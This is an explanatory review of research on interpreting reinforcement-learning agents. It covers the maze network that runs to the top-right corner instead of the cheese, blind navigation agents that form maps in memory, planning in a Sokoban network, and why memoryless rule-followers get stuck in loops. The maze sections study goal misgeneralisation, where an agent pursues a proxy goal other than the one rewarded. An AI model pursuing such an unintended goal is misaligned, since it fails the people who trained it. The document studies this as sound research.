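In another task, the agent had to press a button to release food and then collect it. Dreamer-v3 clearly outperformed the heuristic agent, which did not do significantly better than chance after correction for multiple comparisons. However, the networks received images in which colour marked the correct side of the button to press, and the heuristic agent's rays could not detect which side that was. The heuristic agent may therefore have failed because of what it could sense, not because its rules were simple. A fairer baseline would receive the same images as the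 networks and have one more rule, to approach the button from the coloured side.

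## What did testing show about a network that runs to the top-right corner?

Researchers have applied more of these tests to the rule "it runs to the top-right corner" than to almost any other behavioural rule. The rule describes a neural network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes to find cheese. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a series of such networks. In the simplest case, the cheese was always in the corner square during training. When they later put it in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

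The most closely studied network controls a mouse and was trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes took it, sometimes ran to the top-right corner and occasionally went to neither. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes the network as having 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. The network receives an image of the whole maze at every step and has no memory, so each move depends only on the current image.

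### From videos to variables

An earlier online post with the same title, by Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), records what the researchers noticed in videos of the mouse. It seemed more likely to take the cheese in three circumstances:

- The place where it had to choose was close to the cheese.
- That place was close to the top-right corner.
- The cheese itself was close to the corner.

In one maze, the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it did not make even a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

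To test these impressions, the researchers needed to define where the mouse chooses between the cheese and the corner. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The routes from the start to the cheese and to the corner begin together and split at the *decision square*. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and the run can't show which one the mouse prefers.

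"Close" was also ambiguous, since it could mean the straight-line distance or the number of steps through the maze, and "the top right" could mean the corner square or the whole 5-by-5 region. Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner (2023), in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, tried every combination, plus one measure of the cheese's position in the image, which gave 11 variables. From 10,000 runs they kept 5,239 in which the mouse had a real choice.

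The mouse took the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. The rule "it runs to the corner" is therefore wrong in most of them, and less accurate than always guessing "cheese".

Grietzer and Turner then used *logistic regression*, which adds up weighted variables and converts the total into a probability. With their three most reliable distances, the formula is

z = 1.355 − 1.405a − 0.577b − 0.516c  
probability of taking the cheese = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

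Here a is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, b is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and c is the straight-line distance between the same two points as b. The coefficients are too large for distances counted in squares, so the distances were presumably rescaled so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. On that assumption, the probability is 79% in an average maze and 49% if the cheese is one standard deviation farther from the corner than average.

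This formula predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of held-out mazes, closing 38% of the gap between the baseline and perfect prediction. A version with six distances reached 84.1%, closing 44% of the gap. Perfect prediction is impossible because the mouse chooses its actions at random according to the network's probabilities, so it may behave differently in two runs of the same maze.

### Why some coefficients changed sign

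When used alone, each of the six distances beat the baseline and had a negative coefficient, meaning the mouse was less likely to take the cheese when that distance was greater. In the joint regression, two of the coefficients became positive.

| Distance | Accuracy alone | Coefficient with three distances | Coefficient with six distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line | 77.3% | −1.405 | −2.522 |
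| Decision square to cheese, steps | 75.4% | −0.577 | −1.200 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% | −0.516 | −0.523 |
| Cheese to 5-by-5 region, straight line | 77.5% | not used | +0.282 |
| Cheese to corner, steps | 73.2% | not used | +1.142 |
| Cheese to 5-by-5 region, steps | 73.5% | not used | −0.003 |

(Mini and colleagues print −0.523 without its minus sign, apparently by mistake, since their text says that this coefficient never changed sign.)

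Such flips can happen when variables are strongly correlated. Suppose two distances are almost always equal. A coefficient of −1.4 on the first then gives nearly the same predictions as −2.5 on the first and +1.1 on the second, so the data can't determine how to divide the effect between them. The *variance inflation factor* is the amount by which a variable's correlation with the others multiplies the variance of its coefficient. A value above 4 is a common warning sign. For the two straight-line distances from the cheese to the top right, it was about 108 in the six-variable regression.

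Collinearity is a much smaller problem in the three-variable version, but it remains. The two distances between the decision square and the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, and their variance inflation factors are about 4.65. Grietzer and Turner therefore relied on whether each coefficient kept its sign across many regressions, and gave little weight to its size. Only these three variables kept the sign they had when used alone.

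The effect of the third variable, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, remained doubtful. Leaving it out lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 81.7%, a difference of about seven mazes in a validation set of roughly 1,050. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving it out made no difference. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 13 networks, including the main one, that were trained with different cheese regions. The other two variables had negative coefficients in every network, but the coefficient for this distance was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one.

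Testing gave even less support to the impression that the mouse takes the cheese more often when the decision square is near the corner. None of the four measures of this distance beat the baseline on its own. In the first post's regression, the distance had a coefficient of +1.326, the opposite sign from what the researchers expected. After a reader, Dan Braun, warned them about correlated variables, Grietzer and Turner examined the result further and dismissed it as a statistical artefact.

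They were right to drop the original impression, but the positive coefficient may reflect something real. Because the mazes have no loops, the route from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square, so

steps from cheese to corner = steps from cheese to decision square + steps from decision square to corner

Grietzer and Turner added a fourth variable to their regression, the number of steps from the cheese to the corner. Its coefficient was +1.099, and accuracy rose to 84.1%. The regression already included the number of steps from the cheese to the decision square, so the only new information was the distance from the decision square to the corner. That distance had been dismissed as a variable earlier, when its sign was also positive.

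A commenter on the first post had suggested that a longer walk to the corner may make the mouse less likely to go there, just as a longer walk to the cheese makes it less likely to take the cheese. Grietzer and Turner saw no intuitive mechanism behind the extra variables, and they report no maze edits that test the commenter's explanation.

### Editing the mazes

Regression can't show that a distance causes the mouse's choice, so the researchers also edited mazes by hand. In one pair, they rearranged the walls to make the walk from the decision square to the cheese much longer without changing the straight-line distances. The mouse became far less likely to head for the cheese.

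They measured the probability of the first move towards the cheese, not how often the mouse reached it, because small errors add up over a longer walk even if the mouse's preference is unchanged.

These edits are good evidence that the number of steps matters, and similar edits supported the claim that the distance from the cheese to the corner matters too. However, Grietzer and Turner call this work extensive but not rigorous, and they don't say how many of the edits worked. Edits to the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese were harder to make and gave mixed results, so the doubt about that variable largely remains.

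### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A convolutional layer produces a stack of grids called *channels*, each of which roughly preserves the layout of the image. About halfway through, this network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 *activations*. The researchers looked through the channels and found 11 with positive values where the cheese was. When they moved the cheese, the positive values moved with it.

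A channel can track the cheese without affecting the mouse's behaviour. To test whether these 11 channels affect it, Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze but replaced the channels' values with those from another maze. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

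The difference shows that the channels influence the choice largely by carrying information about where the cheese is. They probably also carry some other information about the maze, because otherwise the second figure should have been zero. The first figure would be below 100% even if the channels were the network's only source of information about the cheese, because the mouse often makes the same choice wherever the cheese is.

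Another measure gave a weaker result. Averaged over every square in 30 mazes, swapping the channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese was elsewhere and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Turner would have expected a stronger result if the channels depended only on the cheese. But the average includes many squares where the position of the cheese may hardly matter, such as those in a corridor with only one way forward, so large changes at a few important squares can have little effect on it.

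The results of the swaps also fit the strongest variable in the regression. In the examples Mini and colleagues show, the mouse went to the false location when that location was near the corner and ignored it when it was far away. The walls and the real cheese had not moved, so the change in the mouse's path must have come from the swapped values.

The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting one activation in one of the channels, number 55, to +5.5. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze, but this worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct route to each square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Because these are per-step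 figures, a mouse at 0.647 would follow a ten-step route without deviating only about 1% of the time.

Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

The researchers also recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese. They called the difference the *cheese vector* and subtracted it from the activations as the mouse moved around. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese, but adding the vector did not make it seek the cheese more. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese from the rest of the network, while adding it gives the network no new information. This explanation fits many mazes, though in some, subtracting the vector made the mouse behave differently from when there was no cheese.

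One commenter asked why the researchers described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "motivation" when it might only encode where the cheese is. Turner replied that by motivation he meant whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards the cheese, including the part that locates it. On either description, the experiments show how the cheese's position enters the decision, but not how the network weighs the cheese against the corner, which is what the behavioural rule is about.

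### Several heuristics or one utility function?

Grietzer and Turner favour an explanation from *shard theory*, which holds that training leaves an agent with several influences on its behaviour, or "shards", whose strength depends on the situation. One shard would draw the mouse to the cheese and another to the top right. During training, moves towards the cheese earned a reward when the mouse, the cheese and the corner were close together, so the pull of the cheese should be strongest in similar mazes.

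The rival explanation is that the mouse acts as though it had one fixed *utility function*, a scale on which the cheese and the corner each have a set value. The values are discounted for each step needed to reach them. If the cheese is worth C and m steps away, the corner is worth K and k steps away, and the discount factor is g, the mouse takes the cheese when

gᵐC > gᵏK

Suppose the cheese and the corner are each worth 10 and the discount factor g is 0.95 per step. If the cheese is 4 steps away and the corner is 10, their discounted values are 8.1 and 6.0, so the mouse goes to the cheese. If new walls lengthen the walk to the cheese to 12 steps, the cheese's discounted value falls to 5.4 and the mouse goes to the corner.

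The simple utility function predicts the result of the step-distance edits as well as competing heuristics do. It also predicts that a longer walk to the corner favours the cheese, which would explain the positive coefficient that Grietzer and Turner dismissed. But it does not include straight-line distance, and the strongest evidence against it is that the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner had an effect in all 13 networks.

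A more elaborate utility function might still work. Grietzer and Turner describe one in which the mouse gains value on every turn for being near the corner, gets a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese and does not take into account that the cheese ends the run. The mouse would then lose little value by fetching cheese near the corner, because it would stay close to the corner on the way. They doubt that this would predict the data well but did not test it.

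They also acknowledge that choices at a single decision square can't show whether the mouse's priorities change as it moves. An agent with shifting priorities and an agent with one complicated utility function could make the same choice there. Telling them apart requires the action probabilities at many squares of the same maze, which would show whether the mouse would set off for the cheese and then turn away while the maze stayed the same.

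### Would a better-trained agent behave differently?

Commenters on the second post objected that the network was too weak, or its training too simple, to support general conclusions. One predicted that as agents improved, "it wants the cheese" would become the simpler and more accurate description. He offered an even bet that Dreamer-v3, the model-learning network from the Animal-AI tests, would find the cheese more than 90% of the time in the same test. Turner said that result would somewhat surprise him. Nobody in the discussion reported running the experiment.

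Turner replied that the network was not weak at its task. It reached the cheese in nearly every training run, and so did a version with a quarter as many channels per layer. The networks trained with cheese in larger regions were also attracted to the corner, and even the one with a 15-by-15 region sometimes missed the cheese. But the same commenter had predicted that this network would succeed in over 95% of test mazes, and Turner agreed that the original results supported this prediction. The commenter admitted that this was an easy test, since a 15-by-15 region covers most of the area in many mazes.

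Later studies suggest that the training mazes matter more than the amount of training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can be nearly optimal in training and still pursue the corner when mazes that distinguish the two goals are rare. If only one training maze in 1,000 distinguishes them, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.1% of the maximum reward. In the paper's experiments, standard training produced this behaviour. A method that selects mazes where the agent falls far short of the best possible score prevented it more reliably, though not always.

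The order in which an agent learns may also explain why the network is still drawn to the corner. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a similar agent with the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of runs and anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed for the top-left region and took the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. This supports the commenters' view that a corner rule can be a temporary stage in learning. However, most of this agent's training runs rewarded it for moving past that stage, whereas the original network could gain almost no further reward once it could find cheese in the 5-by-5 region.

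Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide some evidence for a utility-like description. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, then offered them unfamiliar pairs of objects. For each agent, they gave every object a single score and used the difference between two scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of held-out pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

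But each prediction concerned an agent's choices over 100 mazes, so the effects of distance would largely average out. An agent could have a consistent overall preference for red crosses and still choose the closer object in many mazes. Brown and Young also found that agents kept some attraction to the features of their first goal after training on a second, which is compatible with past rewards leaving several lasting influences.

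It is also unclear how far findings from one network apply to others. Mini's retrained networks behaved similarly to the original, and Trim and Grayston's *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes another maze network with a persistent bias towards the top-right corner. But *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, a study of more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze, found that changing only the random seed in training could change which object an agent preferred.

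## Could the same paths come from a map or a plan?

A record of an agent's runs covers only the situations that arose in them. For an agent with memory, a situation means everything it has observed so far in the run. If two policies choose the same action in every recorded situation, they leave the same paths, and we cannot tell them apart from the record. They may still act differently in other situations, so more runs help only if they include one where the policies differ.

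Suppose a square room is 10 metres on each side. Door A is at the north end of the east wall, and door B is at the north end of the west wall. An agent starts halfway along the north wall, facing east, and its goal lies outside, closer to door A. A wall-follower that keeps the wall on its left walks 5 metres along the north wall and out through door A. An agent with a map takes the same path because it is the shortest way to the goal.

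Now someone closes door A without either agent knowing, so both still walk up to it. The wall-follower treats the closed door as more wall, turns right and goes round the other three sides, walking 30 metres to reach door B. The map-user turns round and walks 10 metres back along the north wall.

This result would rule out that wall-follower, but it wouldn't show that the agent uses a map. The labyrinth agent in "My Way Home" sometimes turned 180 degrees in corners, and an agent with that habit would also reach door B after 10 metres. Moving door B to the south end of the east wall would distinguish this agent from a map-user. The map-user would turn right at the closed door, while this agent would still turn back, away from the nearest exit.

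Vijayabaskaran, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A taxonomy of spatial navigation in mammals*, recommend this kind of test in their review of computational models. They distinguish three navigation strategies by how flexibly an agent can plan:

- In *route navigation*, the agent stores a sequence of subgoals, and reaching one triggers the next. If it misses a cue, it has to backtrack or use another strategy.
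- In *topological navigation*, it stores which places connect, as on a subway map, and can choose another known route when one is blocked.
- In *metric navigation*, it also stores distances and angles, and can plan a shortcut across ground it has never crossed.

All three can produce the same path on an ordinary day.

### Blind agents that follow walls

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) describes trained agents that move along walls but rely on much more than a wall-following rule. Each agent is a cylinder 20 centimetres wide in a 3D replica of a real house. Its goal is a point such as "5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start". It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop, and it must stop within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

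The agent senses only its own motion, which gives it an exact position and heading relative to the start. It has no vision or sense of touch. Its policy is a recurrent network whose memory is a state of 3,072 numbers. During training, the agent earned rewards for shortening the remaining walking distance to the goal and for reaching it.

The test consisted of 1,008 runs in 18 new houses. Wijmans and colleagues measured path efficiency as SPL, "success weighted by path length". A failed run scores zero, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path. An agent that reaches its goal in 16 metres when the shortest path is 10 metres scores 62.5%.

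| Agent | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Wall-following algorithm, told which way to turn | 100% | 46.0% |
| Sighted, with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

The algorithm in the second row is a Bug algorithm, which heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits until it can get past. Each time it hit a wall, an oracle told it whether left or right was better. An observer might well summarise the blind agent's paths with the same rule, since the agent spends most of each run near a wall. But the agent had no oracle and was still considerably more efficient than the algorithm, so the rule leaves out something important.

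Wijmans and colleagues suspected that the agent follows walls because it can find obstacles only by bumping into them and doesn't know the house. To test the second part, they trained the same network in the same way but kept each agent in a single house, with coordinates that stayed the same from run to run. These agents learned almost perfectly efficient paths, with an average SPL of 99%, and did not follow walls. In a new house, they never reached the goal. Wall-following was therefore a response to unfamiliar surroundings, not an automatic result of blindness.

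The internal state also records collisions. A linear classifier, which can only add up weighted values, detected from this state whether the last move had ended in a collision with 98% accuracy. Ten of the state's 3,072 values were enough for 96%. The agent can infer a collision when it tries to move forward and its position changes less than usual. This information would be as useful to a wall-follower as to an agent with a map.

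The length of the agent's memory is harder to reconcile with a simple rule, because a wall-follower needs to remember little more than which side the wall is on. The researchers rebuilt the agent's internal state at every step from only a window of the most recent observations. With a single observation, the agent almost never reached the goal. Its performance kept improving until the window covered about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average. Cutting a trained agent's memory puts it in a condition it never met in training, but agents trained with a 256-step window also performed worse than the full agent.

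### Moving a memory into another agent

The most informative experiment was modelled on a 1973 study by Menzel, in which a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. When released, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of following the person's route.

After a blind agent had reached its goal, Wijmans and colleagues copied its final internal state into a second blind agent, which they had trained to start with such a memory. Both agents started from the same point, in a house where neither had trained. The second agent's SPL was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first.

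That comparison overstates the effect of the memory because the recipient ran only where the first agent had succeeded, and the first agent's average SPL in those successful runs was about 66% (62.9 divided by 0.951). A better comparison is with recipients that started with an empty memory, which scored about 72%. Recipients given the internal state of an untrained network that the researchers had moved along the same path did no better than that. The trained agent's memory therefore added about 13 percentage points.

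It helped just as much when the recipient had to travel from the goal back to the start. A stored list of turns would not easily explain this, because the agent would have to reverse both the list and each turn in it.

Much of the improvement came from leaving out detours. The researchers labelled 216 of the first agent's runs by hand and found that 62% contained at least one *excursion*, a stretch of path that roughly forms a loop, with an average length of 101 steps. The recipients also crossed ground the first agent had not covered. In runs where the first agent was less efficient than average, the recipient was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, and 0.55 metres on the return journey. Since 0.32 metres is little more than one forward step, the typical shortcut was probably modest, such as cutting across a corner of a room.

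The researchers also trained a network to use the agent's final internal state to draw a floor plan of the area within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each drawing by *intersection over union*, the area shared by the predicted and true free space divided by the total area covered by either. The average was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the internal state came from an untrained agent. If the predicted and true free spaces were the same size, these scores would correspond to overlaps of about half and a fifth of each space. When the agent had followed one wall, the network often drew a second wall parallel to it, forming a corridor. Such details depend partly on what the network had learned about houses in general.

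Another network, used to recover the agent's earlier positions from its memory, was less accurate for positions on excursions. The memory therefore favours information useful for reaching the goal over a complete record of the run.

These experiments show that the memory contains information about the layout that another agent can use in both directions. They are weaker evidence of how the original agent uses that information, because the researchers trained the recipient and the drawing network to extract it. Wijmans and colleagues use "map" for any spatial representation that enables behaviour such as taking shortcuts. They don't claim to have met O'Keefe and Nadel's stricter definition of a *cognitive map*, which requires an animal to reach a goal without being told where it starts, whereas the blind agent always receives its position.

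### Pacing that gives a network time to plan

A path that looks like indecision can also come from planning. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that takes the whole board as input and runs three rounds of internal computation before each move. The network sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points for every step. Someone summarising its path might write that it "dithers at the start" or wrongly conclude that it is stuck.

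The researchers trained linear classifiers to predict, from the network's internal state, which way a box would next move from each square. Together, the predictions form a plan. The researchers compared this plan with the network's later moves using an F1 score, which penalises both missed moves and false alarms. At the start of a loop, the score averaged 51%, compared with 68% at the same time in other runs. It rose by 0.96 percentage points per step inside loops and 0.60 outside them. But a poor plan has more room to improve, so these figures alone don't show what the loops are for.

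Interventions gave stronger evidence. When the researchers made the network process the opening board for six extra steps before it moved, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. They also held the network still when it was about to begin a loop, for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed its original path for at least the next 30 steps. When they retrained the network with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, it stood still instead of taking many of its looping steps.

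Some loops may still be accidental. The network also walks in loops after it has made a level unsolvable, and keeps doing so until time runs out. On a plotted path, these loops could look just like the ones that give it time to plan.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) points out that improving with extra time does not prove that a network plans, because other mechanisms might have the same effect. The paper sets three conditions. The network's internal state must represent future actions or their effects, there must be signs that the network evaluates and revises its plans, and changing a plan must change what the agent does.

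To test the last condition, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Their agent, a network of the same type, normally took the short route. They altered its internal state to mark the squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use, and to direct the agent towards the long route. Altering the final layer made the agent walk the long route in 98.8% of trials and push a box along it in 80.6%. Random alterations of similar size produced these results in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively.

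Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on difficult standard levels and had less success. Changing the planned direction of a box worked in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box. Changing the agent's own planned steps worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous count. The plan seems to be mainly about where the boxes will go, so the agent's path shows only part of it.

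A follow-up study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found that the network stores these plans in channels, each linked to a direction. A high value at a square means that a box there will move in that channel's direction. The network extends the planned paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and shortens those that run into obstacles. Erasing what 59 such channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because doing the same to a random 37 of the 59 still lowered the rate by 41.3%.

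It is less certain whether the network compares complete plans and picks the best. Bush and colleagues describe examples where it appears to evaluate a route and then revise it. But the 2024 study found no internal value assigned to each plan and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search this way.

### Paths that look like the work of a map

Observers can also credit an agent with a map it doesn't have. Govoni and Romanczuk's networks, for example, reached an unseen patch without a map or memory. According to a review by Vijayabaskaran and colleagues, an agent that knows only the direction and distance to its goal can take simple shortcuts by heading straight there. Some models store a preferred direction of movement for each place and can reach the goal from new starting points, but have to relearn if the goal moves. The review concludes that direct experimental evidence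 of mammals navigating by metric map is still lacking.

The review applies similar caution to the Braitenberg vehicle. A vehicle that drives towards a light seems to be aiming at it, but aiming, as the review uses the term, requires representing the light's direction and approximate distance. The simplest version does not represent distance, so it may be more accurate to say that it follows the local change in brightness.

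*An Efficient Insect-inspired Approach for Visual Point-goal Navigation* (Lu and Webb, 2026) shows how well an agent can navigate without a map. The agent heads straight for its goal and, after a collision, turns away for a fixed time before trying again. It also stores camera views from just before collisions and just after escapes, and uses them to steer away from similar-looking obstacles.

With no previous training, the insect-inspired agent reached 84% of its goals on the first attempt in 100 tests in virtual buildings, with an SPL of 48%. A network trained on 75 million steps in the same simulator had reached 64% and 46%, though the best trained networks score above 90% on both measures. Even without its camera and visual memory, the agent performed about as well as the network trained on 75 million steps. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of the blind agents, which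 had different houses and senses and four times as many steps.

When Lu and Webb had their agent repeat the same journey, it collided less and found better paths within a handful of attempts. It had learned a set of views to steer away from without building a map, so shorter paths on later attempts are poor evidence of one.

The return journey might reveal more. The blind agents' memory was equally useful in both directions, but the insect-inspired agent would see each obstacle from the other side on the way back, so its stored views should help it less. Lu and Webb kept the start and goal the same on every attempt, so their results don't test this prediction.

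### Inner maps in agents that can see

The evidence from sighted agents is mixed. Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing floor plan in the memory of agents with a depth camera. They suggest that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution, and that blindness removed the easier solutions.

Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, did find information about the layout and the explored area in a sighted agent's memory. They studied 262 runs of a fast-moving physical robot with a camera, depth sensors and estimates of its position. They could also read fairly precise plans from its memory, but only a limited distance ahead. The network's estimate of future reward was related to planning over longer distances. The two groups' agents differ in their sensors, movement and training, so it isn't clear why only one had a readable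 layout in its memory.

In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) trained a recurrent agent that sees only a three-by-three patch of a maze. It reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new mazes. Each time it reached the goal, the researchers returned it to the start without clearing its memory, and its later paths became shorter. They caution that efficient paths don't show that the network represents direction and distance, since it could be relying on memorised patterns.

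They therefore compared the agent's internal state with a numerical description of its paths and found a close correlation. Disturbing the most strongly correlated parts of the state doubled the length of the paths and halved the success rate. The agent evidently needs this information, but a stored sequence of successful turns would also correlate with the path, and disturbing it would also harm performance. The memory transplant is stronger evidence of a map because the recipient could use the memory for a different journey.

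### Which tests separate the explanations?

| Test | Reactive rule | Stored route | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the memory | Nothing changes | The agent loses its place | The agent has to explore again |
| Transplant the memory | There is no memory to transplant | The recipient repeats the route | The recipient takes a shorter path, in either direction |
| Block the usual route | The agent applies its rule to the obstacle | The agent backtracks or gets stuck | The agent takes another known route |
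| Offer a shortcut | The agent takes it only if its rule happens to lead there | The agent keeps to its route | The agent takes it if the map shows where it leads |

Erasing the memory shows whether the agent needs it, but cannot distinguish a map from something simpler, such as a record of the last turn. It can also miss a map stored in the network's weights. The blind agents trained in a single house had learned its layout this way, which became clear when they failed in a new house. The "My Way Home" agent's weights could in principle contain a map too, though its arcs in unfamiliar empty rooms suggest that it did not depend on one.

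A memory transplant needs control memories, as in Wijmans and colleagues' experiment, because the recipient might do well without the transplanted memory. Transplants are also practical only when the two agents store information in the same form.

If a route is blocked, the informative part of the path begins when the agent discovers the obstacle. The experimenter should vary the position of the other exit so that a fixed habit, such as turning round, can't succeed every time.

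A shortcut is most informative if it first leads away from the goal. An agent that knows only the goal's direction has no reason to take it, while an agent whose map includes the shortcut does. The agent must have had a chance to learn where the shortcut leads, since otherwise even an agent with a good map could ignore it.

If researchers can read a plan from the agent's internal state, as in Sokoban, they can also change the plan without changing the surroundings. An agent that then takes the longer route, even though the shorter one is still open, must be using the plan to choose its path.

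## Why do agents that follow simple rules get stuck?

An agent without memory cannot tell that it has been somewhere before. If it returns to an earlier pose, it does exactly what it did the first time, so it gets stuck repeating the same loop.

### The repetition argument

Suppose that nothing in the surroundings changes, that the agent has no memory, and that it always chooses the same action for the same observation. Its pose then determines its observation, the observation determines its action, and the pose and action together determine its next pose. We can write the whole step as a function F:

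next pose = F(current pose)

If the agent has the same pose at steps 40 and 60, applying F gives the same pose at steps 41 and 61, then at 42 and 62, and so on. The agent repeats the same 20 steps forever, so if it has not reached its goal by step 60, it never will.

A successful run by such an agent therefore never contains the same pose twice, although the agent may cross its own path with a different heading. This also limits the length of a successful run. A 10 by 10 grid with four possible headings has 400 poses, so an agent that has not reached its goal after 400 steps must have repeated a pose and is stuck.

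Random actions can break the loop. If the agent acts at random on 2% of steps, a 20-step loop has a 33% chance of containing a random action, so one will probably disturb the loop within a few rounds. But a good path of 200 steps will also contain about four random actions, and one of them may make the agent miss a doorway.

Memory can also break a loop, because the agent is then stuck only if its pose and the contents of its memory both repeat. An agent with one bit of memory can pass through the same pose twice and still succeed if the bit is different the second time. The Sokoban network could walk in a loop and then leave it because its internal state had changed. However, the agent has to store something useful, and store it accurately.

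A change in the world, such as a person walking past, may also free the agent. Its designer cannot count on such changes, and they make the fault harder to reproduce.

### Turning left and right in a corner

An agent can get stuck in a loop while staying in one place. Suppose it has two distance beams, pointing 30 degrees to the left and right of its heading. It goes forward while both beams are at least 6 units long. Otherwise it turns 20 degrees on the spot, away from the side with the shorter beam. This is a reasonable version of "turn away from the nearer wall", and it works along a single straight wall.

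Now place the agent in a right-angled corner, 5 units from each wall, with its heading 10 degrees to the left of the corner.

| Step | Heading | Left beam | Right beam | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° left of the corner | 5.02 | 5.52 | 20° right |
| 2 | 10° right of the corner | 5.52 | 5.02 | 20° left |
| 3 | 10° left of the corner | 5.02 | 5.52 | 20° right |

The pose at step 3 is the same as at step 1, so the agent keeps turning left and right forever. Almost any heading between the two walls leads to the same result. Smaller turns make the swings narrower but do not stop them.

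The rule "always turn right when a wall is near" solves the problem without memory. From the same pose, six right turns bring the agent to a heading where both beams are clear. But the agent will also turn right where turning left would be quicker. It could instead remember which way it started turning and keep turning that way until its path is clear. The labyrinth agent avoided the trap by making much larger turns, of 90 or 180 degrees.

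### What wall-following guarantees

McGuire, de Croon and Tuyls (2018) explain in *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation* that an agent that always keeps the wall on the same side will find the exit of a maze if all the walls connect. Seen from above, connected walls have one continuous edge. An agent that follows this edge in one direction eventually passes every part of it, including the exit.

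An agent that follows walls can get stuck circling a free-standing obstacle. If it starts following the sides of a pillar 2 metres square, it will walk the same 8-metre loop until time runs out. It can also miss a goal in the middle of a room.

The *Pledge algorithm* escapes from detached blocks by storing one number. The agent chooses a fixed direction, such as north, and goes straight until it hits something. It then follows the wall, adding up its turns, with left turns positive and right turns negative, and leaves when the total returns to zero. At a square pillar, it turns 90 degrees right to go along the near side and 90 degrees left at the corner, then continues north. An agent that has turned through a full circle inside a spiral also faces north, but its total is −360, so it keeps following the wall. A compass alone could not distinguish these two cases. The agent has no information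 about where the goal is and can walk past it in open space.

### How much a Bug algorithm has to remember

Bug algorithms do use the direction of the target. The simplest, Com (short for "common sense"), heads for the target. When it hits an obstacle, it follows the edge in a fixed direction until the way towards the target is clear.

A U-shaped wall is enough to trap a robot that follows Com. Suppose the wall is 1 unit thick and open to the south, with a space inside that is 10 units wide and 10 deep. The robot starts 20 units south of the middle of the inner back wall, and the target is 20 units north of that point. The robot hits the back wall, turns left and follows it into the corner, then starts south along the side wall. After one step south, the way towards the target is briefly clear, so the robot leaves the side wall, hits the back wall again and follows it into the same corner.

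The other algorithms escape by storing a little information. The path lengths below follow from the geometry of this example.

| Algorithm | What it stores | When it leaves the wall | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Com | Nothing | The way to the target is clear | Never arrives |
| Com1 | Distance to the target where it hit the wall | The way is clear and the target is closer than the stored distance | 67 |
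| Bug1 | Where it hit the wall, and the closest point to the target so far | It has gone all the way round and returned to the closest point | 138 |
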